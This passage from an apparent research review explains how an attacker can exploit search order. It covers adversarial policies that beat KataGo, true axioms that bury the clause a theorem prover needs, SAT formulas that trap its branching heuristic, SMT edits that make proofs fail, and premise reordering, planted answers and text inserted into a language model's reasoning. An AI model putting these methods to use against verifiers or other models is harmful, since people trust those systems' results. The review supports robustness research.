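| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

On the last two boards, UCT scored the losing move almost the same as its best option. One possible reason was that it had seldom visited the losing move, so the researchers started the search from inside the trap. UCT then recognised the level-3 trap quickly. Even after examining ten times as many positions as minimax needed, it still missed the level-5 trap, and it found the level-7 trap only in some runs. It spent most of its time on positions deeper than the end of the trap, nearly 70 percent in the level-5 trap and nearly 95 percent in the level-7 trap.

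Averaging makes this worse. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, of which 29 leave the player slightly ahead at +0.1 and one wins for the opponent. Minimax values the position at −1, but a search that averages the replies after trying each once values it at +0.06. The average falls towards −1 only as visits concentrate on the winning reply, and that reply may not stand out at first if the win takes several exact moves. UCT and minimax differ in how they combine values as well as in the order they examine positions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure comes from order alone.

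Evaluating positions better did not solve the problem. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman gave UCT the evaluation rule from GNU Chess, an established chess program. Even with 50,000 rounds of search per move, UCT played only about as well as a minimax search that looked two half-moves ahead with the same rule. They also found that 26 of 50 grandmaster games contained at least one "soft trap", where a move costs the player a significant advantage but not necessarily the game.

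These traps arise naturally, but an opponent who knew that a program used UCT could steer the game towards them. Ramanujan and colleagues thought that shallow traps were very unlikely in Go, because territory across the whole board decides the game rather than the capture of a single piece. The attack on KataGo worked by making one capture large enough to decide the game.

### How the KataGo attack works

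Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It could make only legal moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The adversary also uses Monte Carlo tree search. A normal Go program's search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses the program's own. At KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead draws a move from KataGo's policy network, so it favors moves that work against KataGo's likely replies, even if a better reply would refute them. This predicts KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays straight from its policy network without searching, and less well when KataGo searches. Another version of the adversary simulates KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns, which takes more computation.

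The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. A modest amount of search stopped the attack. So did a rule that kept KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games played under that rule.

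Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the new rule, first without search and later with budgets of up to 131,072 visits. This took about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation. The adversary learned to attack large encircled groups, in a sequence that a Go expert on the team described from its games:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks dead in one part of the board.
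2. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside, often while KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

In one game, the adversary started the small group on move 20 and began surrounding the ring on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and the expert thought that someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning to be above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

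| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was stronger than any human at a little over 128 visits. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary used 600 visits. It lost to one of the researchers, a Go novice, and ranked at about novice level on a public server after more than 2,300 games.

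People can also use the attack without a computer's help. After studying the adversary's games, the team's Go expert won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start.

### How much search it takes to find the right move

Win rates are a rough measure of what more search achieves, because KataGo may avoid making rings in the first place if it searches longer, and the adversary's predictions of its moves get worse. Wang and colleagues therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each, the expert picked out the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then had KataGo search these positions again with larger budgets:

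| Visits | Positions in which a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

This is the study's most direct measure of search order. The board, the network and the legal moves did not change, so the table shows how long a losing or inconclusive move stayed ahead of the winning one. In at least six of the ten positions, KataGo needed more than 30 times its original budget to put a winning move first and keep it there. The expert chose positions with clear right and wrong moves, so these figures may not apply to every game.

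The ten positions came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The researchers compared 25 of that version's wins with 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with ten million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring was 6.4 for the early version and 8.4 for the final one. The final adversary had apparently learned to make its decisive move earlier, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the result.

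The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it one billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

### A search problem or an evaluation problem?

KataGo lost every game when it played without search, so the attack works even when there is no search order to exploit. The network itself misjudges rings. Wang and colleagues showed this with pairs of positions that differed only in one or two stones, which completed the ring in one position and broke it in the other. The change had almost no effect on the real state of the game, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, the information may go round and the network may count the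 same liberties more than once, which would make the group look very safe.

Search could correct this mistake, because the rules of Go provide a sound check on the network's evaluation. Once the search has played out the capture, the ring is gone and the network no longer has to evaluate whether it is safe. But the network also guides the search. If it rates the ring as safe, it treats the several moves the adversary needs to surround the ring as wasted, so the search mostly explores other lines and takes a long time to reach the capture. The planners with learned world models had a similar weakness, since the same faulty model guided their search and evaluated the results.

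Examining the right move first would probably not have saved KataGo. The saving move already looked good, but so did the losing moves, and the search had to find the capture to tell them apart. Breadth-first search, which solved Coquelin and Munos's tree easily, would not help either, because even with only 100 moves to consider at each turn, there are 10^16 sequences of eight moves. The attack is best understood as exploiting a faulty evaluation, which then misdirects the search. The final adversary also attacked the search itself by moving the capture further out of reach.

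Knowing how KataGo searches also gave the attacker a small extra advantage. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits. In five of those losses, it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake because it predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search. When the researchers retried those five positions with the version that simulates KataGo's search, the adversary found the right move in three of them with 100 simulated visits and in all five with 100,000.

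KataGo's developers had dealt with some earlier weaknesses by giving the network extra information. For example, Go programs often misjudge *ladders*, long chases across the board in which each player has only one sensible move at a time, so KataGo includes separate code that works out ladders exactly and passes the result to the network. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach only works if developers already know about a weakness and can write code for it. Before this attack, nobody knew that a player could consistently make KataGo misjudge rings.

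### Training KataGo against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it to correct the faulty evaluation by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the newest network, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, using about half the computation of its original training. It won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, and seven of 40 games with 100,000. It still captured a ring, but in the game the researchers published, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. The new version was also more specialised, and its win rate against the older KataGo network fell from 97.3 to 55.8 percent.

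Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The third was a new Go program whose neural network was a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings.

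New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
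| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, with many stones open to capture | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary set up a position where KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, apparently to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received a list of the moves it forbade. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

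Extra search also helped KataGo after the nine rounds of training. The adversary that made long rings was trained with less than 5 percent as much computation as the defended program. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but almost never won at 4,096. The final adversary from the nine rounds, trained with 26 percent as much computation as the defended program, generalised better and still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A human player would notice little difference between the rings and find them all about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had not learned the general idea from its many examples.

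The result for the vision transformer suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against the transformer, won 2.5 percent of its games against it when it used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the cause may be self-play, which all these programs train by. A program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that makes rings on purpose.

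The defences did increase the computation needed to find new attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They therefore suggest that a program might become robust by training against a large enough variety of attacks, if researchers can find ways to generate them with less computation. They also propose updating the program while an attacker is still probing it, so that the attacker can't train against a fixed version, as all these adversaries did.

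The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well Go programs from 2025 and 2026 resist such attacks. Replaying the published attacks against a current program would not settle the question, because KataGo had learned to beat the original adversary by May 2023 and still lost to a retrained one.

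## Theorem provers and solvers sent down unproductive paths

KataGo could not reliably check its evaluation until its search had played out the capture. Theorem provers can check any finished proof exactly, but they have to find one before they run out of time or compute, and whether they do often depends on the order in which they search.

Automated theorem provers such as Vampire and E take a list of axioms and a conjecture and look for a proof by contradiction. The prover adds the negated conjecture to the axioms and rewrites everything as *clauses*, statements of the form "A or B or C" in which any part may be negated. It then combines clauses to derive new ones. If it derives the *empty clause*, a contradiction, it has proved the conjecture.

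Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, describes the *given-clause loop* that most of these provers use. The prover keeps an active set of clauses, which starts empty, and a passive set, which starts with all the input clauses. It then repeats three steps:

1. It selects one clause from the passive set.
2. It moves that clause to the active set.
3. It combines the clause with the other active clauses in every permitted way and adds the results to the passive set.

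The first step, choosing a clause from the passive set, largely determines the search order. Schulz and Möhrmann report in *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving* that this set can hold about 30 million clauses after five minutes, which makes the choice hard. Provers mostly use two simple rules. Selecting the oldest clause imitates breadth-first search, while selecting the lightest clause, the one with the fewest symbols, is a best-first search. Light clauses tend to be general, and the empty clause has no symbols.

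Schulz and Möhrmann tested the prover E on 13,774 problems believed to be provable, with five minutes for each:

| How E selected the next clause | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Always the oldest | 4,930 |
| Always the lightest (best version) | 5,340 |
| The lightest ten times, then the oldest once | 7,385 |
| A tuned mixture of five rules | 8,423 |

The first two rules solved 6,329 different problems between them, so mixing them in one search worked better than running each separately. About 80 percent of the proofs came within the first second.

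### Burying a clause under true facts

An attacker can exploit a preference for light clauses without adding anything false. Suppose that the prover will complete its proof as soon as it selects one particular input clause, which has 12 symbols. The attacker adds three true axioms:

- 1 is a whole number.
- If *x* is a whole number, so is the number after *x*.
- If *x* is a whole number, so is twice *x*.

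In the prover's notation, the first axiom is whole(1), which has two symbols. From it, the prover derives whole(next(1)) and whole(double(1)), with three symbols each, then four facts with four symbols, and so on. (It treats next(1) and double(1) as different unless its axioms show they are equal.) A prover that always selects the lightest clause goes through all 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such facts with fewer than 12 symbols before it reaches the clause it needs. If that clause had 22 symbols, more than a million facts would come first.

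Now suppose the prover selects the oldest clause every eleventh time, as in the ten-to-one mixture. If the original problem had 20 clauses, there are now 23, so at most 22 are older than the one it needs. The prover therefore selects that clause no later than its 23rd pick by age, which is its 253rd selection overall. This limit is the same whether the clause has 12 symbols or 22. In general, if the prover picks every *n*th clause by age and *p* clauses are older than the one it needs, it selects that clause within *n*(*p* + 1) selections. Each extra axiom the attacker puts ahead of the clause adds at most *n* selections to the limit.

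This kind of selection is called *fair* because the prover eventually selects every clause. The limit is much weaker for proofs that need several heavy clauses in succession. Schulz and Möhrmann report that the number of waiting clauses grows roughly as the square of the number already processed. After 253 selections, there could be about 64,000 waiting clauses, so a heavy clause derived at that point might wait another 700,000 selections. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) says that Vampire will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may not finish in a reasonable time.

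Schulz and Möhrmann found that fair selection helps provers on ordinary problems. Their problems contained no planted axioms, so the results don't measure how well it resists an attacker.

Suda replaced Vampire's usual rules for choosing clauses with a neural network that scores each clause. With about ten seconds per problem, the new version solved 20 percent more problems than Vampire's default strategy. The network ignores the names of symbols, so an attacker could not mislead it by renaming them. But the new version uses a single queue ordered by score, with no turns for the oldest clause, so the limit on how long a clause can wait no longer applies. An attacker who learned which clauses scored well could try to supply many of them.

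### Formulas that trap a SAT solver

SAT solvers work with a simpler logic. They try to assign true or false to each variable in a formula so that every clause is satisfied, or prove that no such assignment exists. *DPLL*, the older method, guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values this forces, and backtracks when it reaches a conflict, where some clause can no longer be satisfied. Modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), which also finds the cause of the conflict and adds a clause that prevents it from recurring.

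The *branching heuristic* decides which variable to guess next. VSIDS, a widely used heuristic, keeps a score for each variable. After each conflict, it multiplies all the scores by a number below 1, such as 0.95, and adds 1 to the score of every variable involved. The solver then guesses the variable with the highest score, so its guesses concentrate on the part of the formula where conflicts have recently occurred.

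A CDCL solver's proofs use a single rule, *resolution*, which derives "A or B" from "A or *x*" and "B or not *x*". If the solver always guessed the best variable, it could find proofs nearly as short as the shortest resolution proofs. In *Hard Examples for Common Variable Decision Heuristics*, Vinyals (2020) proved that solvers using several practical heuristics take time exponential in the size of the formula on some formulas that have short resolution proofs.

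Vinyals designed the formulas specifically to trick the heuristics. Each formula contains an easy part, which has a short proof that no solution exists, and a hard part, for which every resolution proof is extremely long. "Pitfall" clauses connect the two parts:

1. The solver almost always begins by setting two of the easy part's variables to false in a way that triggers a pitfall.
2. The pitfall forces values on all the variables in one copy of the hard part and ends in a conflict.
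3. The scores of those variables rise, so the solver guesses them next.
4. Guessing them always leads to another conflict before the solver gets to anything else, so it never returns to the easy part.

Restarting the search doesn't help, because the solver keeps its scores. The theorem assumes that the solver first tries "false" for each new variable and, for some heuristics, that it breaks ties in a certain way.

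Vinyals gave four solver setups up to an hour for each formula and shuffled the variables and clauses in 32 ways. None of the four solved any of the larger formulas. On the smaller ones, their average times ranged from 10 to 44 minutes. A solver with a fixed order that began with the easy variables solved every formula in less than a second. Only the order of the guesses changed, so this is a clear order effect. The manipulation was deliberate, but it targeted solvers in an experiment rather than a system in use.

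The writer of such a formula can know a short proof of the answer even though the solver times out. The writer needs to know only that the solver favours variables from recent conflicts, not its random seed or starting order. Vinyals found that making about a fifth of the guesses at random helped, but the hardest formulas became only "barely" solvable within an hour.

A fixed order is not a general defence either. In *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*, Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) cite a proof that fixed-order solvers also miss some short proofs. They add that no deterministic method can always find short resolution proofs unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. But their own result favours the practical heuristics. On one family of formulas, CDCL with a version of VSIDS needs only polynomial time, while DPLL needs exponential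 time even with the best possible guesses.

Formulas from real applications are usually much easier for solvers than Vinyals's. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) notes that solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware checking, software analysis and planning that have millions of variables.

### Harmless edits that make a proof fail

SMT solvers extend SAT solvers with arithmetic, arrays and other mathematics, and programmers use them to verify software. A tool such as Dafny or F* turns the claim that code meets its specification into a query, and the solver tries to show that no counterexample exists. Programmers have long complained that a proof can fail after they rename a variable or move a lemma.

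Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how often this happens. They took 17,043 queries from six verified software projects and made random changes that don't affect a query's meaning. They shuffled its statements, renamed its symbols or changed the solver's random seed, and made 60 versions with each method. A query counted as unstable if the solver proved some versions but not others within 60 seconds. (More precisely, its success rate had to be clearly between 5 and 95 percent, or the three methods had to give different verdicts.)

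With the newest version of the solver Z3, 2.6 percent of the queries were unstable, and the figure reached 5.0 percent in one project. In that project, shuffling the statements exposed more unstable queries than renaming or reseeding did. The researchers tried longer time limits of up to 150 seconds in two projects, and the unstable share stayed about the same.

They also found 285 queries that were stable in a 2019 version of Z3 but unstable in a 2020 version. Two small edits to Z3 accounted for 192 of these queries. Both edits affected how Z3 orders the alternatives in an "or" statement. Z3's developers had independently identified the same edits and have since made a fix.

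The problem can be much worse for hard queries. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, ran 60,000 shuffled queries on Z3 and another solver, cvc5, with a 20-minute limit. Between 0 and 9 percent of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Among model-checking queries on which at least one solver had already timed out, 29 percent were unstable on Z3. Some queries took nearly 16 minutes in their original order but almost no time in the best order.

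These studies measured accidental fragility, using random changes that weren't chosen to make the solver fail. An attacker with a copy of the solver could test changes in private and submit one that makes it fail. If 30 percent of shuffles make a query fail, the attacker would find one in about three tries on average, and it would then work every time on a solver that behaves like the copy. A query that fails in only 1 percent of shuffles would count as stable, but an attacker could break it in about 100 tries on average. The share of unstable queries therefore doesn't show how many an attacker could break.

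In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues think that most of this instability comes from engineering problems that developers can fix. They examined 11 unstable queries and traced the instability to bugs in Z3 in six cases, poor settings in two, and users' misunderstandings of how Z3 treats certain hints in three. They did not choose the 11 systematically, so instability in other queries may have different causes.

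One of their queries closely resembles the example with whole numbers. It was just 14 lines long, and Z3's running time depended heavily on a number that appeared only in a redundant statement. Anyone who could choose that number could have slowed Z3 down without changing the query's meaning. With a different setting, Z3 finished instantly whatever the number was.

### Choosing premises from a large library

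A query usually includes far more facts than its proof needs. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) examined five of the six projects from the Mariposa study, where queries often contained thousands of statements. The solver's proof for a typical query used 0.06 to 3.76 percent of these statements, depending on the project. When the researchers kept only the statements the proof had used, 78 percent of the 545 unstable queries became stable.

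This is good evidence that irrelevant facts can disrupt a search. Adding facts never removes a proof, because anything that follows from a set of statements still follows when more are added. The extra facts, which again nobody had planted, can therefore do harm only by affecting the search.

*Premise selection*, the task of choosing which facts to keep, is difficult because it happens before the proof is found. Zhou and colleagues' method, SHAKE, starts with a list of the symbols in the goal. In its simplest version, facts that share a symbol with the goal are at distance 1. SHAKE adds the symbols in those facts to the list, puts any further facts that share a symbol with the list at distance 2, and so on. It then removes the most distant facts.

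The simplest version worked poorly because one complicated fact with many symbols could make nearly everything else count as relevant. An attacker could write such a fact on purpose. The improved version examines the contents of a general statement ("for every *x*…") only after the symbols the solver needs to apply it have appeared. It reduced instability by 29 percent on Z3 and 41 percent on cvc5. An attacker could still try to make a useless lemma look relevant by writing it with the goal's symbols.

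Extra facts sometimes cause little trouble. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) tested four projects written for the verification tool Verus. Giving the solver more background facts slightly increased instability in most of them and reduced it in one.

Language models that write proofs in Lean also have to find useful lemmas, often in Mathlib. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) compared successful and failed proofs in seven Lean projects. In most of them, proofs failed more often when the theorem came with more surrounding Lean code. In the project with the longest contexts, most theorems with more than 40,000 characters of context remained unproved. Irrelevant material may be part of the reason, but theorems with longer contexts also tend to be more complex. A direct test would give a model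 the same theorem with and without planted lemmas.

These models can also call Lean's automatic proof commands, such as aesop, which runs a best-first search over lemmas that programmers have tagged for it. *FormalMATH* (2025) reports that overusing such commands can greatly enlarge the search and cause timeouts. Someone who could add tagged lemmas to a shared library might deliberately cause the same problem.

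One way to limit wasted effort is to abandon an unpromising approach to a proof. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that uses a model's failed attempts to estimate the cost of another attempt and its chance of success. The controller then decides whether to continue or to break the theorem down in a new way. This might get a model away from a decoy sooner, but an attacker could try to design a decoy that makes failed attempts look like progress.

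### What a proof checker cannot fix

Lean's kernel can protect users of other provers too. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) describes a version of Vampire that exports its proofs to Lean, which rechecks each step. An attacker who controls the search order can then cause a delay or a timeout, but cannot get a false theorem accepted except through a rare bug like the one in Lean's kernel.

*MathAdv* (2026) found that language models sometimes prove only a weaker statement than the stated theorem or skip a case. Lean also rejects these proofs, because they leave a claim unresolved.

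A timeout can still mislead people who treat it as evidence against the theorem. For *MathlibLemma* (2026), people examined 138 lemmas that language models had failed to prove and proved 107. An attacker who makes a prover time out may therefore cast doubt on a true statement without producing any proof.

As with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, somebody also has to check that the stated goal is the intended one. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a sorting program and prove that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this goal, and the proof is very short. If the AI tries short programs first, it will find this one before any program that sorts the input. The goal should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. An attacker who writes the specification can leave such a gap on purpose, and even a perfect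 checker will accept the resulting decoy.

Inconsistent axioms are more dangerous, because anything follows from a contradiction. Verification tools often let programmers assume facts about code that nobody has written yet. A team might assume that a function named "largest" always returns an item from the list it receives. An empty list has no items, so this assumption creates a contradiction. A solver could use it to "prove" that a faulty program is correct, much as the decision agents proved false-looking claims about actions they would not take. Lean would accept such a proof too, but it can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can look for suspicious ones.

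Solvers that work by contradiction stop at the first contradiction they find, even if it is unrelated to the goal. Many can list the statements they used, and if the negated goal is not among them, the axioms must contradict each other. But such a contradiction can go unnoticed for a long time. Zhou and colleagues explain that general statements often come with patterns that determine when the solver applies them. If the assumption about "largest" has such a pattern, the solver may not find the contradiction until a query applies the function to an empty list.

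If the program is correct, the search order can determine whether the solver finds a genuine proof or the unwanted one. If the program is faulty, only the unwanted proof exists, so changing the search order can delay the false result but not reliably prevent it.

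## Language models given misleading premises and first steps

Most questions people ask language models have no automatic checker like Lean, which can reject a faulty proof. The model has to detect its own mistakes, and whether it does can depend on the order of information in its input and output.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the text the model has already written. If a model starts a maths problem with the wrong method, it will probably continue with that method. A model that never reconsiders is like a depth-first search without backtracking.

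*Reasoning models*, which developers train to think at length before answering, can abandon one attempt and try another, writing "Wait" or "Alternatively" when they switch. Unlike in a tree search, the abandoned attempt stays in the text and can still influence what the model writes later. The budget is a limit on tokens. The stopping rule is the model's decision to end its thinking and answer, and the checker is the model's own judgement, which is not sound.

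Suppose that a model starts a certain kind of problem correctly with probability *p*, and that a correct start always leads to the right answer. If the model recovers from a wrong start with probability *r*, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. An attacker who supplies a wrong start reduces this to *r*. If *p* = 0.8, accuracy falls from 83 to 15 percent when *r* = 0.15, but only from 99 to 95 percent when *r* = 0.95.

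*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a reasoning model's first step was wrong, its final answer was likely to be wrong too. A "step" here is a whole attempt, up to the point where the model writes "Alternatively". This result doesn't measure *r* well, because hard problems cause both bad starts and bad answers. To separate the effect of a bad start from the effect of difficulty, researchers have to give the model a wrong first step on a problem it can otherwise solve.

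### Reordering the premises

The simplest experiments change only the order of the information in the prompt. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested four models of the time on logic puzzles with invented words. A typical puzzle lists rules such as "If fum, then wozz" and facts such as "Alice is duve", and the model must prove that Alice is wozz. The conclusion always followed from the rules and facts, and an answer counted as correct only if every proof step was valid.

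The researchers wrote each puzzle with its rules in several orders. In the easiest version, the rules appeared in the order in which the proof uses them. These are the results for puzzles that needed 12 rules:

| Model | Rules in proof order | Rules in mixed order | Rules in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
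| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

PaLM 2-L's accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points when the rules were in reverse order. On some shorter puzzles, the two weaker models dropped from over 65 percent accuracy to below 25 percent. These drops are a clear order effect, because every version of a puzzle contains the same rules and facts.

The models' most common error was usually inventing a fact. Chen and colleagues explain that the models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared. When the next rule did not yet apply, a model would sometimes make up the missing fact and continue. Invented facts invalidated 8.5 percent of PaLM 2-L's proofs when the rules were listed in proof order and 30 percent when they were listed in reverse order.

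An invented fact makes the proof invalid, but the conclusions of these puzzles were still true. An attacker who wants a false conclusion would care more about another error, in which the model outputs that the conclusion can't be proved. GPT-4-turbo made this error in 0.5 percent of cases with the rules in proof order and in 10.5 percent with the rules partly shuffled. GPT-3.5-turbo's error rate rose from 24.5 to 55 percent.

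The researchers also added five or ten rules that the proof didn't need. This further lowered the accuracy of both models they tested, GPT-4-turbo and PaLM 2-L, and made the order of the rules matter more. The extra rules worked much like the true but useless axioms that can delay a theorem prover in reaching a clause. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by Shi and colleagues (2023), in which accuracy dropped sharply when a problem included irrelevant context. Such a drop could come from the added text alone, regardless of where it appears.

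A second set of experiments used ordinary word problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He ends up with 240 of them. All four models solved this version, but all four failed when the sentence about the lost bills came near the end, even though it still said he lost them on the way home. One model subtracted the 10 bills last and got 290.

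Across 220 such problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 percent and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3 to 51.8 percent. To help choose the new orders, the researchers ran a program that tried one order after another until a model failed, and they used that order if the correct answer stayed the same. The drops are therefore probably larger than random shuffling would cause. An attacker with a copy of the model could choose orders the same way.

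Changing the order can also help. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave 38 models 383 problems designed to provoke a human fallacy. Here is an example of the fallacy:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because John may have the queen while Sally happens to have a king. In an earlier experiment, 60 percent of human participants said that it does follow. According to the theory behind the problems, people hold the two alternatives in mind and drop the second as soon as Sally's king seems to match the first.

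Reversing the premises significantly reduced such fallacies in many of the models, probably because when the fact about Sally comes first, there are no alternatives yet for it to eliminate. But Richardson and colleagues had kept only problems for which the theory predicted a fallacy in the original order, so reversing the premises of an ordinary problem might have no effect or even cause a fallacy. A user who doesn't know which order is better could ask the question with the premises in several orders and take the most common answer.

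### A planted answer

An attacker can also add a wrong answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models school maths problems with a worked solution, then asked for the answer. All the steps were correct, but in the attacked version the last line stated a wrong answer.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy with the right last line | Accuracy with the wrong last line | Gave the planted answer |
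|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral (7) | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3 (8) | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14) | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3 (14) | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 96% | 94% | 1% |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model's network, a rough measure of its size.)

The steps had little effect on the smaller models' answers. When Garcia corrupted the steps but left the right answer in the last line, the smallest Qwen model still answered correctly 95 percent of the time. It also followed a wrong last line 69 percent of the time when it had written the rest of the solution itself.

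Garcia then ran the control that most such studies lack, using the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a milder wording of the wrong answer. As the last line of the solution, the wrong answer misled the model in 59 percent of cases. In a header before the question, it misled the model in 2 percent. The position of the wrong answer therefore mattered a great deal, but the later position was the dangerous one. (The header also carried the label "Context", so the two versions differed in slightly more than position.)

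This is the opposite of a decoy that works because it comes early. The prompt already contained a solution, so the model didn't have to search for one, and it mostly repeated the last answer it was given. The experiment doesn't show that a model would ignore an early wrong answer if it had to work out the solution itself.

### Text planted in the model's own reasoning

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested 15 open-weight reasoning models on maths questions that every model had solved eight times out of eight. They cut off a model's reasoning partway through, added the opening of the same model's reasoning about a different question, and let it continue from there. The added text began with "Wait. Let me think", as though the model had changed direction by itself.

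A model recovered if it still answered the original question correctly. On average, the models did so 74.9 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent without the planted text. The rate depended heavily on where the text went in:

| Model | Planted at the very start | Planted 20% of the way through | Planted 60% of the way through | Planted after the model's first paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
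| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 48.5% | 77.0% | 82.5% | 91.5% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 21.0% | 70.5% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 53.0% | 79.5% | 88.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5% | 74.5% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 16.5% | 29.0% | 41.0% | 55.0% |

This comparison doesn't quite test the effect of placing the same text later, because a model interrupted at 60 percent has already written more than half of a correct solution. Some of the difference may come from that correct reasoning rather than from the text's position. A stricter test would give the model the same planted text and the same partial solution in both orders.

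The last column is better evidence for an order effect. The first paragraph of a model's reasoning usually just restates the question, so it adds almost no information. Letting R1-Qwen-32B write this paragraph before the interruption still raised recovery from 21.0 to 74.5 percent. Li and Goyal think that restating the question anchors what follows. But the rerun also changed the scores for later interruptions, where the model should already have written its opening paragraph, so some of the gain may have another cause.

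Strong problem solvers did not always recover well. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average score on the maths benchmarks but recovered only a third of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovered. Training can also pass on this weakness. Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions recovered less often than those trained on solutions from two other models, although their benchmark scores were similar.

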